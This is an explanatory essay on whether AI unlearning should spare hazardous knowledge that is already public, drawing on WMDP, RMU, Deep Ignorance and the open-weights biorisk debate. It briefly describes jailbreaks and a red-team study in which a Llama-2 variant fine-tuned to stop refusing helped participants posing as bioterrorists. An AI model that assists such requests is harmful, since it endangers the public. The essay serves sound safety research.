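# Should unlearning target only hazardous knowledge that is not publicly available?

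## What knowledge removal is and what "publicly available" can mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include a good deal of biology, chemistry and computer security. Some of that material could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, so developers and academic researchers have looked for ways to remove such knowledge from models or keep models from learning it. Much of what they target is in journals, textbooks and code repositories that anyone can open. Whether they should target knowledge of that kind, or only knowledge that people can't get elsewhere, depends a lot on what "public" means.

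An invented but realistic example, with nothing at stake, makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Suppose a company made a reel-to-reel tape recorder in the 1960s and then went bankrupt, and no copy of its repair manual survives. A hobbyists' newsletter gives the length of the drive belt. A polymer-chemistry paper explains why rubber rollers of that period turn to tar and which solvent cleans them. A German thesis on archive conservation describes how to realign the playback head, and an obituary of the chief engineer mentions that the firm changed the motor halfway through production.

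### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's *weights*, to make the right token slightly more likely. If the newsletter's sentence appears often enough in training, these adjustments make the correct belt length the likely continuation, without anyone entering it directly. The finished model can then give the belt length without consulting a document.

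Researchers have observed models acquiring facts during training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses synthetic biographies, so that a model can correctly predict certain words only from knowledge it picked up in training. *LMEnt* (2025) traces knowledge from training data to a model's internals. In its experiments, a model acquired facts in the first 20,000 training steps, then continued to both learn and forget facts, learning the highest share in the last 20,000 steps.

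A fact is spread across a model's weights and usually comes from more than one source. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of "Biden is the US president", an association found across news articles, books and casual messages. He expects such a fact to be harder to remove than a car accident in Palo Alto and easier than the daily sunrise, because more facts depend on a more fundamental one. This is a plausible intuition rather than a measurement. By the same reasoning, the belt length would be easy to remove, but the principles of magnetic recording would not.

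Reading a text in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. If the owner pastes the newsletter into her question, the model can report the belt length even if its weights never held it. Researchers call answering with a relevant text supplied *open-book*, and answering from the weights alone *closed-book*. Open-book sources are easy to edit. Liu points out that a developer could keep contested texts in an external database and delete them on request. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no way to find and cleanly delete one piece of information from a trained model.

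### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

Suppose now that a developer wants its model to stop helping with this recorder.

The most common approach is *refusal training*. The developer trains the model on examples of politely declining questions about the recorder, but the belt length stays in the weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse, but notes that attackers can word a prompt so that the model answers anyway (a "jailbreak").

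*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The developer needs a *forget set* of text containing the knowledge to remove (here, the newsletter, the thesis and the rest) and a *retain set* of text containing what the model should keep, such as general electronics and ordinary prose. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, under which the model should neither exhibit nor retain anything the forget set demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change.

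Li and colleagues propose one method for removing knowledge, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). It acts on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text.

1. Feed the original model two prompts, "You are a novice at tape-recorder repair" and "You are an expert at tape-recorder repair", and subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. The result, *h*, is a direction that stands for not knowing the subject.
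2. For each text in the forget set, take the original model's activations and add a multiple of *h*. The forget loss is the squared distance between the new model's activations and that target.
3. For each text in the retain set, the retain loss is the squared distance between the new model's activations and the original ones.
4. Adjust the weights to make the total, L = L_forget + α · L_retain, as small as possible.

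The number α sets how strongly the procedure protects everything else. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, the target for hazardous text is fixed random noise instead of a novice's activations. In both versions, only the forget and retain sets specify what knowledge to remove. If the forget set is too broad, the model loses knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

The line between unlearning and refusal training is blurry. Barez and colleagues count fine-tuning a model to reply "I don't know" as one kind of unlearning, though from the outside that reply looks much like a refusal. Bogen and colleagues argue that most methods called unlearning only make certain outputs less likely, and arguably have nothing to do with unlearning.

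In *pretraining data filtering*, the developer removes chosen documents before training, so the model never learns them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. Their full pipeline keeps any document with fewer than two matches to a keyword list and uses a small classifier to select which of the others to drop. In the main training phase, the team used the keyword list alone, which dropped 8.42% of documents. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The larger drawback is that filtering can't repair an existing model, so a developer who finds a gap in the filter has to train again from the start.

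*Removal* covers both unlearning and filtering, though Bogen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for methods that eliminate the influence of training data. Even filtering doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included holiday photographs taken at Disney parks. A model trained on no text about the tape recorder might also work out a reasonable repair from what it learned about similar machines. And O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use a text that a user or a search tool supplies.

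### Describing the hazard

Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Publishing the most dangerous facts in a benchmark would defeat its purpose, so they wrote questions about what they call precursors, neighbours and components. All three are *precursor knowledge*, which means published facts that lead towards, lie next to or form part of something more dangerous. If the dangerous thing were a complete repair of the recorder, a course on tape mechanisms would lead towards it, the manual of a sister model would lie next to it, and the belt length would form part of it.

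Most precursor knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial uses. The solvent that cleans the rollers, for example, is useful to every sound archive. Removal causes *collateral loss* when it takes away harmless or beneficial abilities along with its target. Developers can limit this loss through *structured access*, which gives vetted users a more capable version of the model than the public gets.

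Whether removing knowledge is worth doing depends on how much the model helps. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it, and it depends heavily on what other tools the comparison group has. Suppose 100 amateurs attempt the repair with a search engine and 20 succeed, while another 100 have a search engine and a model and 35 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group had no tools at all and only 3 succeeded, the same model would seem to add 32 points, more than half of which the web could have supplied. An *internet-only baseline* is a comparison group that may search the web but may not use an AI model.

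*Marginal risk is* the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and sources make possible. A rough estimate multiplies the number of people who would try to cause harm, the extra share who would succeed because of the model, and the harm each success would do. The estimate is too low if the model also leads more people to try.

### Four senses of "public"

People who call information already public may mean any of four things, and the tape recorder example shows how much these meanings differ.

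In the weakest sense, a fact is publicly available if it is *published somewhere*, in a text that an outsider may lawfully read, even if that text is only in a library basement or behind a journal's paywall. Every fact about the recorder is publicly available in this sense.

*Findable by a non-expert* is a stricter standard. The owner knows that her recorder plays slowly and leaves black smears on the tape, but not that chemists have a name for what happened to the rubber. Without that name, she is unlikely to find the polymer paper. An expert would find it in a minute, which is one reason experts tend to overestimate how available information is.

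A reader may also find a text and not *understand* it. The thesis describes the head alignment in full, but to follow it a reader needs German, an oscilloscope and knowledge of what to look for on its screen.

The most demanding sense of "publicly available" is *already assembled into a usable whole*. The obituary mentions that the firm changed the motor, so the newsletter's belt length is right only for early machines, and an owner of a later one who relies on the newsletter will fit the wrong belt. She won't find a warning in any single source, because neither writer had a reason to mention both the motor and the belt. To produce a working procedure, someone has to notice the conflict and put the steps in order, and nobody has done that in print.

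So the solvent, for example, may have been in print for decades and still be unavailable to the owner in every other sense. The senses also aren't strictly nested. A complete manual could survive in a single archive that no search engine covers, so it would be assembled but hard to find.

Chat models can help fill these gaps. If a model was trained on all four sources, the owner can describe the black smears in her own words, ask for a simpler explanation if the first is unclear, and perhaps get the steps in the right order. Bogen and colleagues describe two similar cases that are hazardous. In one, the user already has a recipe from another source but can't follow it until the model explains the difficult parts. In the other, the user lacks a single piece that is innocuous on its own. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge, which is typically local, like a particular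 fact, and capability, which comes from many pieces working together and can be harmful even when each piece is not.

The gaps matter because much of the stated worry concerns novices. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it wrote that it "could not rule out" the model significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain or use weapons of this class, a statement O'Brien and colleagues quote. We learn rather little about what such people could do alone from knowing that information is published somewhere, but much more about what a trained virologist could do.

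### The restriction and its rivals

In a footnote, Bogen and colleagues consider the objection that the user in their examples might have found the same information with a search engine, in which case it is doubtful that the model made the task substantially easier. They set the question aside as outside their scope. The proposal discussed here would make that objection a rule by limiting unlearning to hazardous knowledge that is not publicly available.

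*The restriction* is the view that removal should target only knowledge that is not publicly available. A developer following it would list the hazardous knowledge its model has or could acquire, cross out everything public, and remove the rest. What this requires depends on what "public" means. If it means published somewhere, the developer crosses out nearly the whole list. If it means findable, understandable and assembled, the developer crosses out only what a novice could download and follow today, which leaves a lot to remove.

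One rival is *topic-wide removal*, which takes out hazardous topics whether or not anyone has published them. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built works this way, since it selects documents by topic, regardless of who else can read them. They also chose to filter too much rather than too little. In the recorder example, topic-wide removal would take out the newsletter, the thesis and probably a fair amount of material about tape machines in general.

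The other alternative is *grading by averted risk*. The developer estimates how much marginal risk removing each target would avert, and weighs that against the collateral loss. Public availability is evidence that removal would achieve little, but a published fact could still rank high if novices never find it. The developer could also give a low rank to an unpublished fact that helps nobody.

The choice has large practical consequences because models learn mostly from public text. O'Brien and colleagues drew most of their training data from DCLM, an openly available collection of web pages. Their filter dropped about one document in twelve, but it would have dropped essentially none of those pages if they had applied the restriction literally. Li and colleagues write that some of the biology they target is knowledge a low-skilled actor can readily get from routine online sources. A literal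 restriction would leave only confidential or leaked documents that ended up in the training data, and conclusions that a model reaches by itself and that appear in no text.

The looser readings leave more to remove, but some of it is hard to target because filters and forget sets work on documents. If hazardous knowledge is not public because nobody has put its parts together, then no document contains the whole, and a developer can target it only through those parts, which are public.

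## The arguments for and against sparing published knowledge

The case for the restriction has four steps:

1. Someone who wants to misuse a published fact can look it up.
2. Removing the fact from a model therefore averts little harm.
3. Removal also takes the fact away from students, doctors and engineers who would have used it well.
4. Developers shouldn't make legitimate users pay for so little safety.

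If these steps hold, the restriction follows. Most of the disagreement is about the word "can" in the first step, because people differ in their ability to find published information. A trained virologist can look up nearly anything in print, but the owner of the tape recorder won't find the polymer paper.

These premises come mostly from a debate in 2023 and 2024 over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, which lets anyone download a model, modify it and run it in private. None of the participants proposed limiting unlearning to hazardous knowledge that is not public, but their debate also depended on how much a model adds to the sources people already have.

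### Measuring what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how a researcher would measure this. They ask for the marginal risk of deliberate misuse, with closed models or older technology such as web search as the baseline. A full analysis, in their view, has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
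2. Describe how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences society already has.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition, including with new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Whether information is already public matters most when an analyst assesses what a model adds to existing risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia, for example, only duplicates a risk that already exists. Two trials found that models gave no significant advantage over internet access, which suggests that information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks anyway. Intervening after an attacker has the information might do more good.

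This supports the restriction, but Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the existence of another route as decisive. When they applied the framework to automated detection of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of the open models of early 2024 to be low, partly because attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been making such images with Photoshop for years, but open models made this much easier for non-experts. So an older route lowers the marginal risk only to the extent that the people in question could have used it.

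They also say that the framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks. Anyone using it to defend the restriction would have to show separately what legitimate users lose.

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, makes the same demand more bluntly. It checks the evidence behind a policy paper on open models and biological weapons, and sets out two principles. The *Principle of Substitution* requires evidence that models provide information people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. For instance, there is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia already does. The *Blocker Principle* requires evidence that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If something else accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty,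 a model can remove only the other 0.1%.

Only the Principle of Substitution specifically supports limiting unlearning to unpublished knowledge. If a lack of equipment and bench skills is what holds attackers back, removing unpublished knowledge also prevents little harm, and the Blocker Principle becomes an argument against removal in general. 1a3orn applies Substitution on the condition that using the other source involves "only a little inconvenience". How inconvenient it is to get a given fact elsewhere, and for whom, is an empirical question.

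O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point, although they built a filter that removes published biology. The filter's main weakness is that a model can still use text from a search tool. They respond in a footnote that a model in this situation probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool directly. If they are right, the weakness matters less, but the filter is also less useful, at least for anything a search tool can find. They also assume that a person can do about as much with a search tool as a model can.

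### The exchange over one experiment

Much of this dispute formed around a single study by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and told them to pose as bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Participants questioned the ordinary version of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, and a version trained further to stop it refusing. They could also search the web for papers and other material that the models couldn't supply.

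The ordinary model almost always refused overtly malicious requests, while the uncensored one nearly always tried to help. Some participants got nearly all the key information from the uncensored model within one to three hours, and one came very close to getting everything, but nobody did.

An obvious gap in the study by Gopal and colleagues is that no group searched the web without a model. They write that online resources and scientific publications contain enough to map out several feasible routes, and they drew up their checklist of key information by outlining those routes. Experts could therefore map the routes from public sources, but the study doesn't show whether its 17 participants could have. When Kapoor and colleagues scored the study against their six steps, they found the threat clearly described, the existing defences partly covered and the other four steps missing. Six of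 the seven misuse studies they scored were incomplete, though they add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that a model simplifies material for non-experts, saves them from searching through many pages and helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They don't claim that it provides information people couldn't otherwise obtain. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they write. This is partly a claim about how many people try, and comparing success rates wouldn't measure that, even with a perfect control group.

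1a3orn replied that if good web search had arrived only in 2020, the passage by Gopal and colleagues would make just as much sense with "Google search" in place of language models, yet few people would conclude that governments should outlaw search engines. 1a3orn added that if the claim is really about future models, an experiment on Llama 2 does little to support it.

The thought experiment works well against a ban on open models, but less well against removing hazardous knowledge from them. The equivalent of removal would be a search engine that leaves a few narrow topics out of its index, and someone could accept that while finding a ban on search absurd. 1a3orn comes close to saying so. Gopal and colleagues had trained the uncensored model further on published virology papers, and reported that this made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn objects that they describe no experiment showing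 this, but adds that if it is true, a model that never learned virology should be safe to release.

In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, one of Gopal's co-authors accepted that a search-engine control would have made the study more rigorous, but stood by the claim about future models. Another commenter compared the matter to programming, where you can spend hours learning online how to build a web app or ask ChatGPT to build it. This is a fair reason not to base the case for the restriction on how poorly the models of 2023 performed.

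A commenter who worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation to which several of the study's authors belonged, said that researchers in the field often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic route for non-experts. The commenter admitted that a researcher who misreads secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information must be above reproach in the reasoning it makes public, and should pay critics to collaborate with it. Unlearning faces the same problem, because the best argument for removing a particular published fact may be a demonstration of how a novice would use it, which nobody can responsibly print.

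### Splitting uplift in two

Both sides of that exchange compared a model with the internet. A developer deciding what to remove needs to compare the full model with the same model without the target knowledge. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, gives closed models and pre-existing technologies as the usual baselines for marginal risk. Neither provides the comparison the developer needs, though Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

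Take one kind of attacker and one removal target. Let

- S be the attacker's chance of success with the internet alone,
- M be the chance with the internet and the full model, and
- R be the chance with the internet and a model from which the developer has removed the knowledge.

Uplift is M − S. Adding and subtracting R splits it into two parts:

M − S = (M − R) + (R − S)

Removal can prevent only M − R, the part that depends on the removed knowledge. The model still contributes R − S without that knowledge, for example by explaining a paper or planning the work.

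In the earlier example of the amateur repairers, S was 20% and M was 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If R, the success rate of amateurs using the reduced model, is 22%, removal averts 13 of those points. If the reduced model can search the web and soon retrieves the missing information, R might be 33%, and removal would avert only 2 points. A trial that compares the full model with the internet alone would give the same result in both cases, because it doesn't measure R.

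Supporters of the restriction are right that removal achieves nothing on a target where uplift really is zero, but they are wrong to infer from low average uplift that nothing is worth removing. An attacker who finds the reduced model useless can go back to searching alone, so R shouldn't fall much below S, and M − R can't be much larger than the uplift. R could still fall below S for people who trust a bad model. Participants in the study by Gopal and colleagues lost considerable time to invented facts and citations.

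But an average covers many targets and many kinds of people. Suppose a model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on one task in ten and makes no difference to the rest. The average uplift is 2 points, which a trial with 100 people in each group could hardly distinguish from chance, yet removing the knowledge behind that one task might reduce success on it by up to 20 points. Attackers also vary, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the related point that the real risk depends on whom AI tools help most.

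Small differences also matter more when the harm is very large. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* roughly estimates that releasing open models that significantly help amateurs would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than having only well-safeguarded closed models. Most of these deaths come from a rise of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the paper assumes killed 30 million people. A rise of exactly 0.1% would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so the total depends on how far the rise exceeds 0.1% and on some pandemics being worse than COVID-19.

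The estimate is very uncertain, as its author says, because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. But no trial could detect an increase of 0.01 percentage points in an attempt's chance of success, and with ten serious attempts a year, that increase would raise the yearly chance that one succeeds by 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is also for the harm from releasing such models at all, so it doesn't show how much of that harm a developer would avert by removing the knowledge.

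Supporters of topic-wide removal make the opposite mistake when they treat high uplift as proof that removal helps. R may come close to M if the reduced model can search or the user pastes in a paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. But this only tested reading, since the models didn't have to find the abstract themselves. R could still be well below M for a fact that is hard to find.

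The footnote about search tools amounts to a claim that S, R and M are close together wherever a search tool can supply the information. This seems roughly right for a single fact, but the claim needs separate evidence for a long task in which a novice has to find, understand and combine many facts.

### What a search leaves out

Opponents of the restriction say that, besides retrieving facts, models find scattered material, combine it, explain it and help when something goes wrong. Gopal and colleagues report that Llama 2 summarised papers, suggested search terms and estimated a budget, and they compare a capable model to a tutor who knows every field.

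There is some evidence that assembling public material is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even for proxy material. But an attacker needs only one route, not a survey of the field, so this figure is better evidence of the value of expert curation than of the cost of an attack.

The best reply is that these abilities mostly survive removal. A model with no virology in its weights can still summarise a virology paper, so good tutoring raises R along with M. Explanation therefore probably falls mainly into R − S. Troubleshooting is harder to classify. Someone whose experiment has failed may not know which paper describes the mistake, and a model trained on hundreds of such papers might recognise it when a reduced model would fail to retrieve the right one. M − R could then be substantial even though all the papers are public.

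A second gap between publication and use is that non-experts don't know what to search for. One of Gopal's participants wrote that the models were mostly helpful as a starting point for finding papers, even though the papers they named were often fake. By contrast, 1a3orn concluded after a handful of Google searches that most of the alarming information in an earlier study, which shares some authors with Gopal's, is extremely easy for a non-expert to find. But 1a3orn had just read that study, and so knew what to look for.

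A stronger reply is that the missing search term is often harmless, so an ordinary textbook, or a model that still knows general biology after unlearning, may supply it. A single successful search then leads to the rest of the information. The objection is therefore strongest for models that can't search, and for facts that a novice wouldn't find by describing the problem in their own words.

A website can take down a hazardous page, but a developer can't recall model weights that someone has already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues count this inability to recall weights among the distinctive properties of open models. In the decomposition, S and R both fall when the page disappears from the web, while M stays the same, so having removed the knowledge from the model becomes more valuable. A developer who followed the restriction on release day would have left that knowledge in, because it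 was public at the time.

However, published texts have copies too. A journal article sits in many libraries and on many hard drives, so taking down one web page may change S very little. The argument therefore applies mainly to open models and to material with few copies, such as an obscure post that its author later withdraws. The developer of a closed model can revisit the decision whenever a source disappears.

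Some opponents also question how much legitimate users would lose. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, in another footnote, that a company could filter dual-use knowledge out of a closed model and then let the model consult a database of it when serving trusted users. This form of structured access turns the filtered model's ability to use supplied text into an advantage. But it requires the company to control who uses the database, and it doesn't help legitimate users the company hasn't vetted, such as the student with a textbook question whom supporters of the restriction have in mind.

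The last objection concerns knowledge that nobody has published. One commenter on 1a3orn's post argued that catastrophic bioterrorism would probably require new viruses that aren't publicly known today. The commenter quoted Gopal and colleagues, who write that, with one notable and largely inaccessible exception, the scientific literature doesn't yet feature viruses particularly likely to cause a new pandemic if released. This seems at first to favour limiting unlearning to non-public knowledge, since the most dangerous knowledge isn't public and unlearning should target it.

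Some hazardous knowledge appears in no document, but a model can derive it from published facts. Suppose that facts A and B are both in print and together imply a dangerous conclusion C that is not. A model that has learned A and B, and reasons well enough, can work out C when someone asks. Training it not to state C leaves it able to derive C again. Removing A or B would be a more lasting approach, but a rule that spares published knowledge forbids removing either. Li and colleagues defend their choice of targets partly on similar grounds, because they expect unlearning precursors to also weaken the more dangerous knowledge built on them.

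Supporters of the restriction answer that A and B are usually ordinary science with far more good uses than bad, so removing them would take away a lot of useful knowledge. They add that a model that can search may read A and B and derive C from the prompt. The benefit of removing precursors therefore depends on whether models reason better with facts they learned in training than with facts they have just read, and on whether a model that lacks both A and B would know to look for them together. A test that gives the model the relevant abstract doesn't measure whether it would know to look.

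## What the benchmarks and forget sets contain

Researchers have described what they put into their benchmarks and forget sets, so we can check how much of what they remove is public. Most of the work on biology and computer security draws on WMDP, directly or indirectly. O'Brien and colleagues call its biology questions widely used for testing safeguards, and they took the keywords for their own filter from its forget set. In this research, "hazardous knowledge" therefore largely means what Li and colleagues chose to include in WMDP.

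The initial release by Li and colleagues contained 4,157 questions and introduced the unlearning method CUT. The revised version has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the variant with a fixed random target.

### From threat models to questions

Li and colleagues started with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where a language model could help. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that such an attacker might run into, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality.

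In biology, the steps are choosing a threat, designing it, building it, testing it, learning from the result and releasing it. The questions cover the history of biological weapons, published research that made pathogens more transmissible or virulent, viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), virus reconstruction, ways around controls on materials, and laboratory measurements. The team added nothing about the release step beyond what the historical questions contain, because they thought more would be too sensitive.

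In a cyberattack, the attacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, delivers that code, and then keeps control of the machine. Li and colleagues emphasize finding weaknesses and writing exploits, which can take years for a valuable target. They note that once someone packages an exploit into a common toolkit, people with much less skill can use it. So a weakness may be published months before a ready-to-use exploit for it is public.

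The chemistry questions run from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon, but Li and colleagues use them only for measurement, because they weren't sure that removing the chemistry knowledge would justify the damage to a model's general abilities. They think biology is the best candidate for removal because some of it, such as the history of biological weapons programmes, is almost purely offensive. They expect a model could lose that history without much harm to medicine or defence.

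Much of that history is online, so a supporter of the restriction would be unlikely to start with it. Li and colleagues pick it because losing it would do little harm. They reason similarly about viral vectors. They acknowledge the large benefits for gene therapy, but expect wide public access to the information to have little value and possibly do harm. In both cases they weigh good uses against bad ones, and don't seem to consider whether the information is already public.

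### Why a public benchmark tests public knowledge

Li and colleagues consider availability when deciding what to publish, because they don't want to give attackers the most dangerous facts. But they also object that companies and governments kept earlier evaluations private and limited them to a few specific scenarios, which left outside researchers with little to use in developing safeguards. They therefore sort knowledge into three levels and publish questions only about the middle one.

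| Level | Biology | Computer security | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | General biology | General computer security | Keep |
| Yellow | Expert-level virology | Groundwork for finding vulnerabilities | Test and remove |
| Red | Instructions for a weapon | Ability to attack critical infrastructure | Weaken by removing yellow |

These levels rank knowledge by hazard, not by public availability. General biology and expert virology are both published, and some red knowledge may be too.

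Questions can come near the red level without entering it by covering precursors, neighbours or components of the knowledge in it. Research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor of work on entirely new ones, so Li and colleagues expect that unlearning it will also remove much of the knowledge needed for that work. Questions on chemistry topics such as procurement vary widely in hazard, so the team chose ones close to the boundary. A cyberweapon's components include the part that spreads it and the part that does the damage, and the team asked about components that are mainly offensive.

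The team then immediately dropped any question that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the worry was about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export controls on military and dual-use technology.

The biology topics had to be informative about what models shouldn't pass on, yet "unlikely to cause significant additional risk despite their open disclosure". The team thus applied a marginal-risk test to its own publication. WMDP therefore consists of knowledge that experts judged safe to post on the internet, and a supporter of the restriction will ask why a model can't hold it too. One answer is that a model can tutor people in a way that a list of questions can't. But the main answer from Li and colleagues is that removing yellow knowledge is a way to weaken red knowledge, which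 works only if removing the first also weakens the second.

Their remark about routine online sources concerns two of the biology topics, reconstructing viruses and widening access to pathogens. They say that a low-skilled actor can readily obtain most of this knowledge, which is a much stronger claim than that it is published somewhere. If they are right, even a fairly loose version of the restriction might spare these topics. However, the claim is an expert judgement of what novices can find, and it comes from a passage about what is safe to print.

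### The texts behind the removal

Li and colleagues use WMDP's questions only to measure what a model knows. They don't train on the questions, because they want methods that can remove a whole area of knowledge using a limited sample of text, called the forget set.

For biology, the forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature, including papers the team used to write the questions. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 documents in this set. For computer security, the team searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages on offensive techniques. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content about attacks, and the team kept only passages scoring 9 or higher. The team instructed Mixtral not to count textbooks and other resources that discuss attacks without enough clear detail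 to carry one out.

Every document in both sets is therefore published somewhere, and a literal version of the restriction would leave both sets empty.

A looser version of the rule, sparing only what a novice could download and follow today, would treat the biology and computer security sets quite differently. The PubMed papers in the biology set are for specialists, and a novice would struggle to find the right ones or understand them. The rating step for the GitHub passages in the computer security set selected text with instructions clear enough to act on. A developer who applied the looser rule might therefore still remove much of the biology set but little of the computer security set. This prediction is rough because Mixtral rated passages for detail, and a very detailed passage can still be too hard for a beginner to follow.

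O'Brien and colleagues also mention that people have to register before they can download the biology forget set. Each paper in it is already public, so registration is probably required because a list of relevant papers chosen by experts saves the reader the hardest part of the search, though it might just be general caution. If the collection is more hazardous than its parts, removing them may still be worthwhile even though every part is public.

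The team also compiled retain sets of general biology papers and of GitHub passages on subjects such as databases and operating systems. For RMU, they used Wikipedia articles instead, because the method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. This procedure doesn't specifically protect ordinary virology, and accuracy on neighbouring subjects falls.

### The withheld questions

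While building the benchmark, the team identified 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them private. They could use these questions to test the proxy. If unlearning public precursors also weakens more dangerous knowledge, accuracy on the private questions should fall along with accuracy on the public ones.

In the revised paper, Li and colleagues ran this test on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, before and after RMU. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing would score 25%). Its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to that on the public ones, both before and after RMU. Li and colleagues had already claimed in the initial release that unlearning the public material also removes knowledge of the withheld questions. In that release, CUT lowered the public score from 65.5% to 29.3%.

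I think this is decent evidence that removal spreads to neighbouring knowledge.

The model lost its ability to answer the withheld questions, even though nobody had selected them as targets. With only 122 questions, a measured accuracy of 31% is compatible with a true value from about 23% to 39%, but the fall in accuracy is much larger than this uncertainty.

The spread may not be very selective, though. RMU also greatly reduced accuracy on introductory virology, so the model may have done worse on the withheld questions because the method damaged its knowledge of virology as a whole. A developer who accepts that loss could still count the result as a success, but it is weaker evidence that removing a particular precursor removes the specific hazard it leads to.

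Experts flagged the withheld questions as sensitive, which does not mean the answers were unpublished. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B did about as well on these questions as on the public ones, which suggests that much of this knowledge was in print. A model trained mostly on public text presumably learned most of the answers there, unless it inferred them from related facts or picked up clues in the wording. If the answers were public, a literal reading of the restriction would exempt a good deal of red knowledge from unlearning, along with the yellow. Supporters of the restriction can reply that removing this knowledge would avert little harm because it is already public.

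Restricting unlearning to unpublished hazards runs into the dilemma behind WMDP, because a developer would need texts that contain those hazards. Compiling them would create the kind of collection that Li and colleagues took care not to publish, and the restriction would rule out the alternative of targeting related public knowledge. The developer could keep the collection private, as the team did with its 122 questions, but a leak would do more damage than a leak of public papers. Removing unpublished knowledge might also remove related published knowledge, in which case the restriction wouldn't fully protect legitimate users. Li and colleagues tested only whether removal spreads from public to sensitive questions.

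### Whether the knowledge matters to an attack

Lower accuracy on sensitive questions doesn't show that an attack has become harder. Li and colleagues take a low benchmark score as evidence that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They infer less from a high score, because the model may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps.

They also respond to the objection that reagents and equipment are the real bottleneck in biology. They argue that these obstacles may shrink as laboratories automate, more companies take on outsourced work and amateur biology spreads. Some knowledge also helps people get past the obstacles, such as knowing about gaps in the checks that suppliers run on orders. And knowing about a more dangerous threat raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain, because anyone who gets past them can do more harm.

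The point about suppliers' checks is the most convincing because it identifies a specific kind of knowledge and how it would help an attacker, but it covers only a small part of the benchmark. The point about automation is a forecast, and better controls could offset the trend. Li and colleagues themselves recommend one such control, universal screening of synthetic DNA orders. The argument about expected damage assumes that the attacker wouldn't otherwise have learned of the more dangerous threat.

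All of this addresses 1a3orn's Blocker Principle, which is about whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. It doesn't address the Principle of Substitution, which is about whether they could get the information without a model. Someone who can easily read online about a gap in suppliers' checks doesn't need a model to learn about it.

### How much a score reveals

WMDP is also an imperfect measure of the knowledge it covers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology questions. Zephyr-7B originally scored 63.7%, about 39 points above guessing, and the longest-answer rule gets 21 of those points without any knowledge of biology. A high score could therefore reflect a lot of test-taking skill, though this doesn't show that Zephyr-7B used the rule.

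O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the list of choices so that the model can't compare them. The researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected for length.

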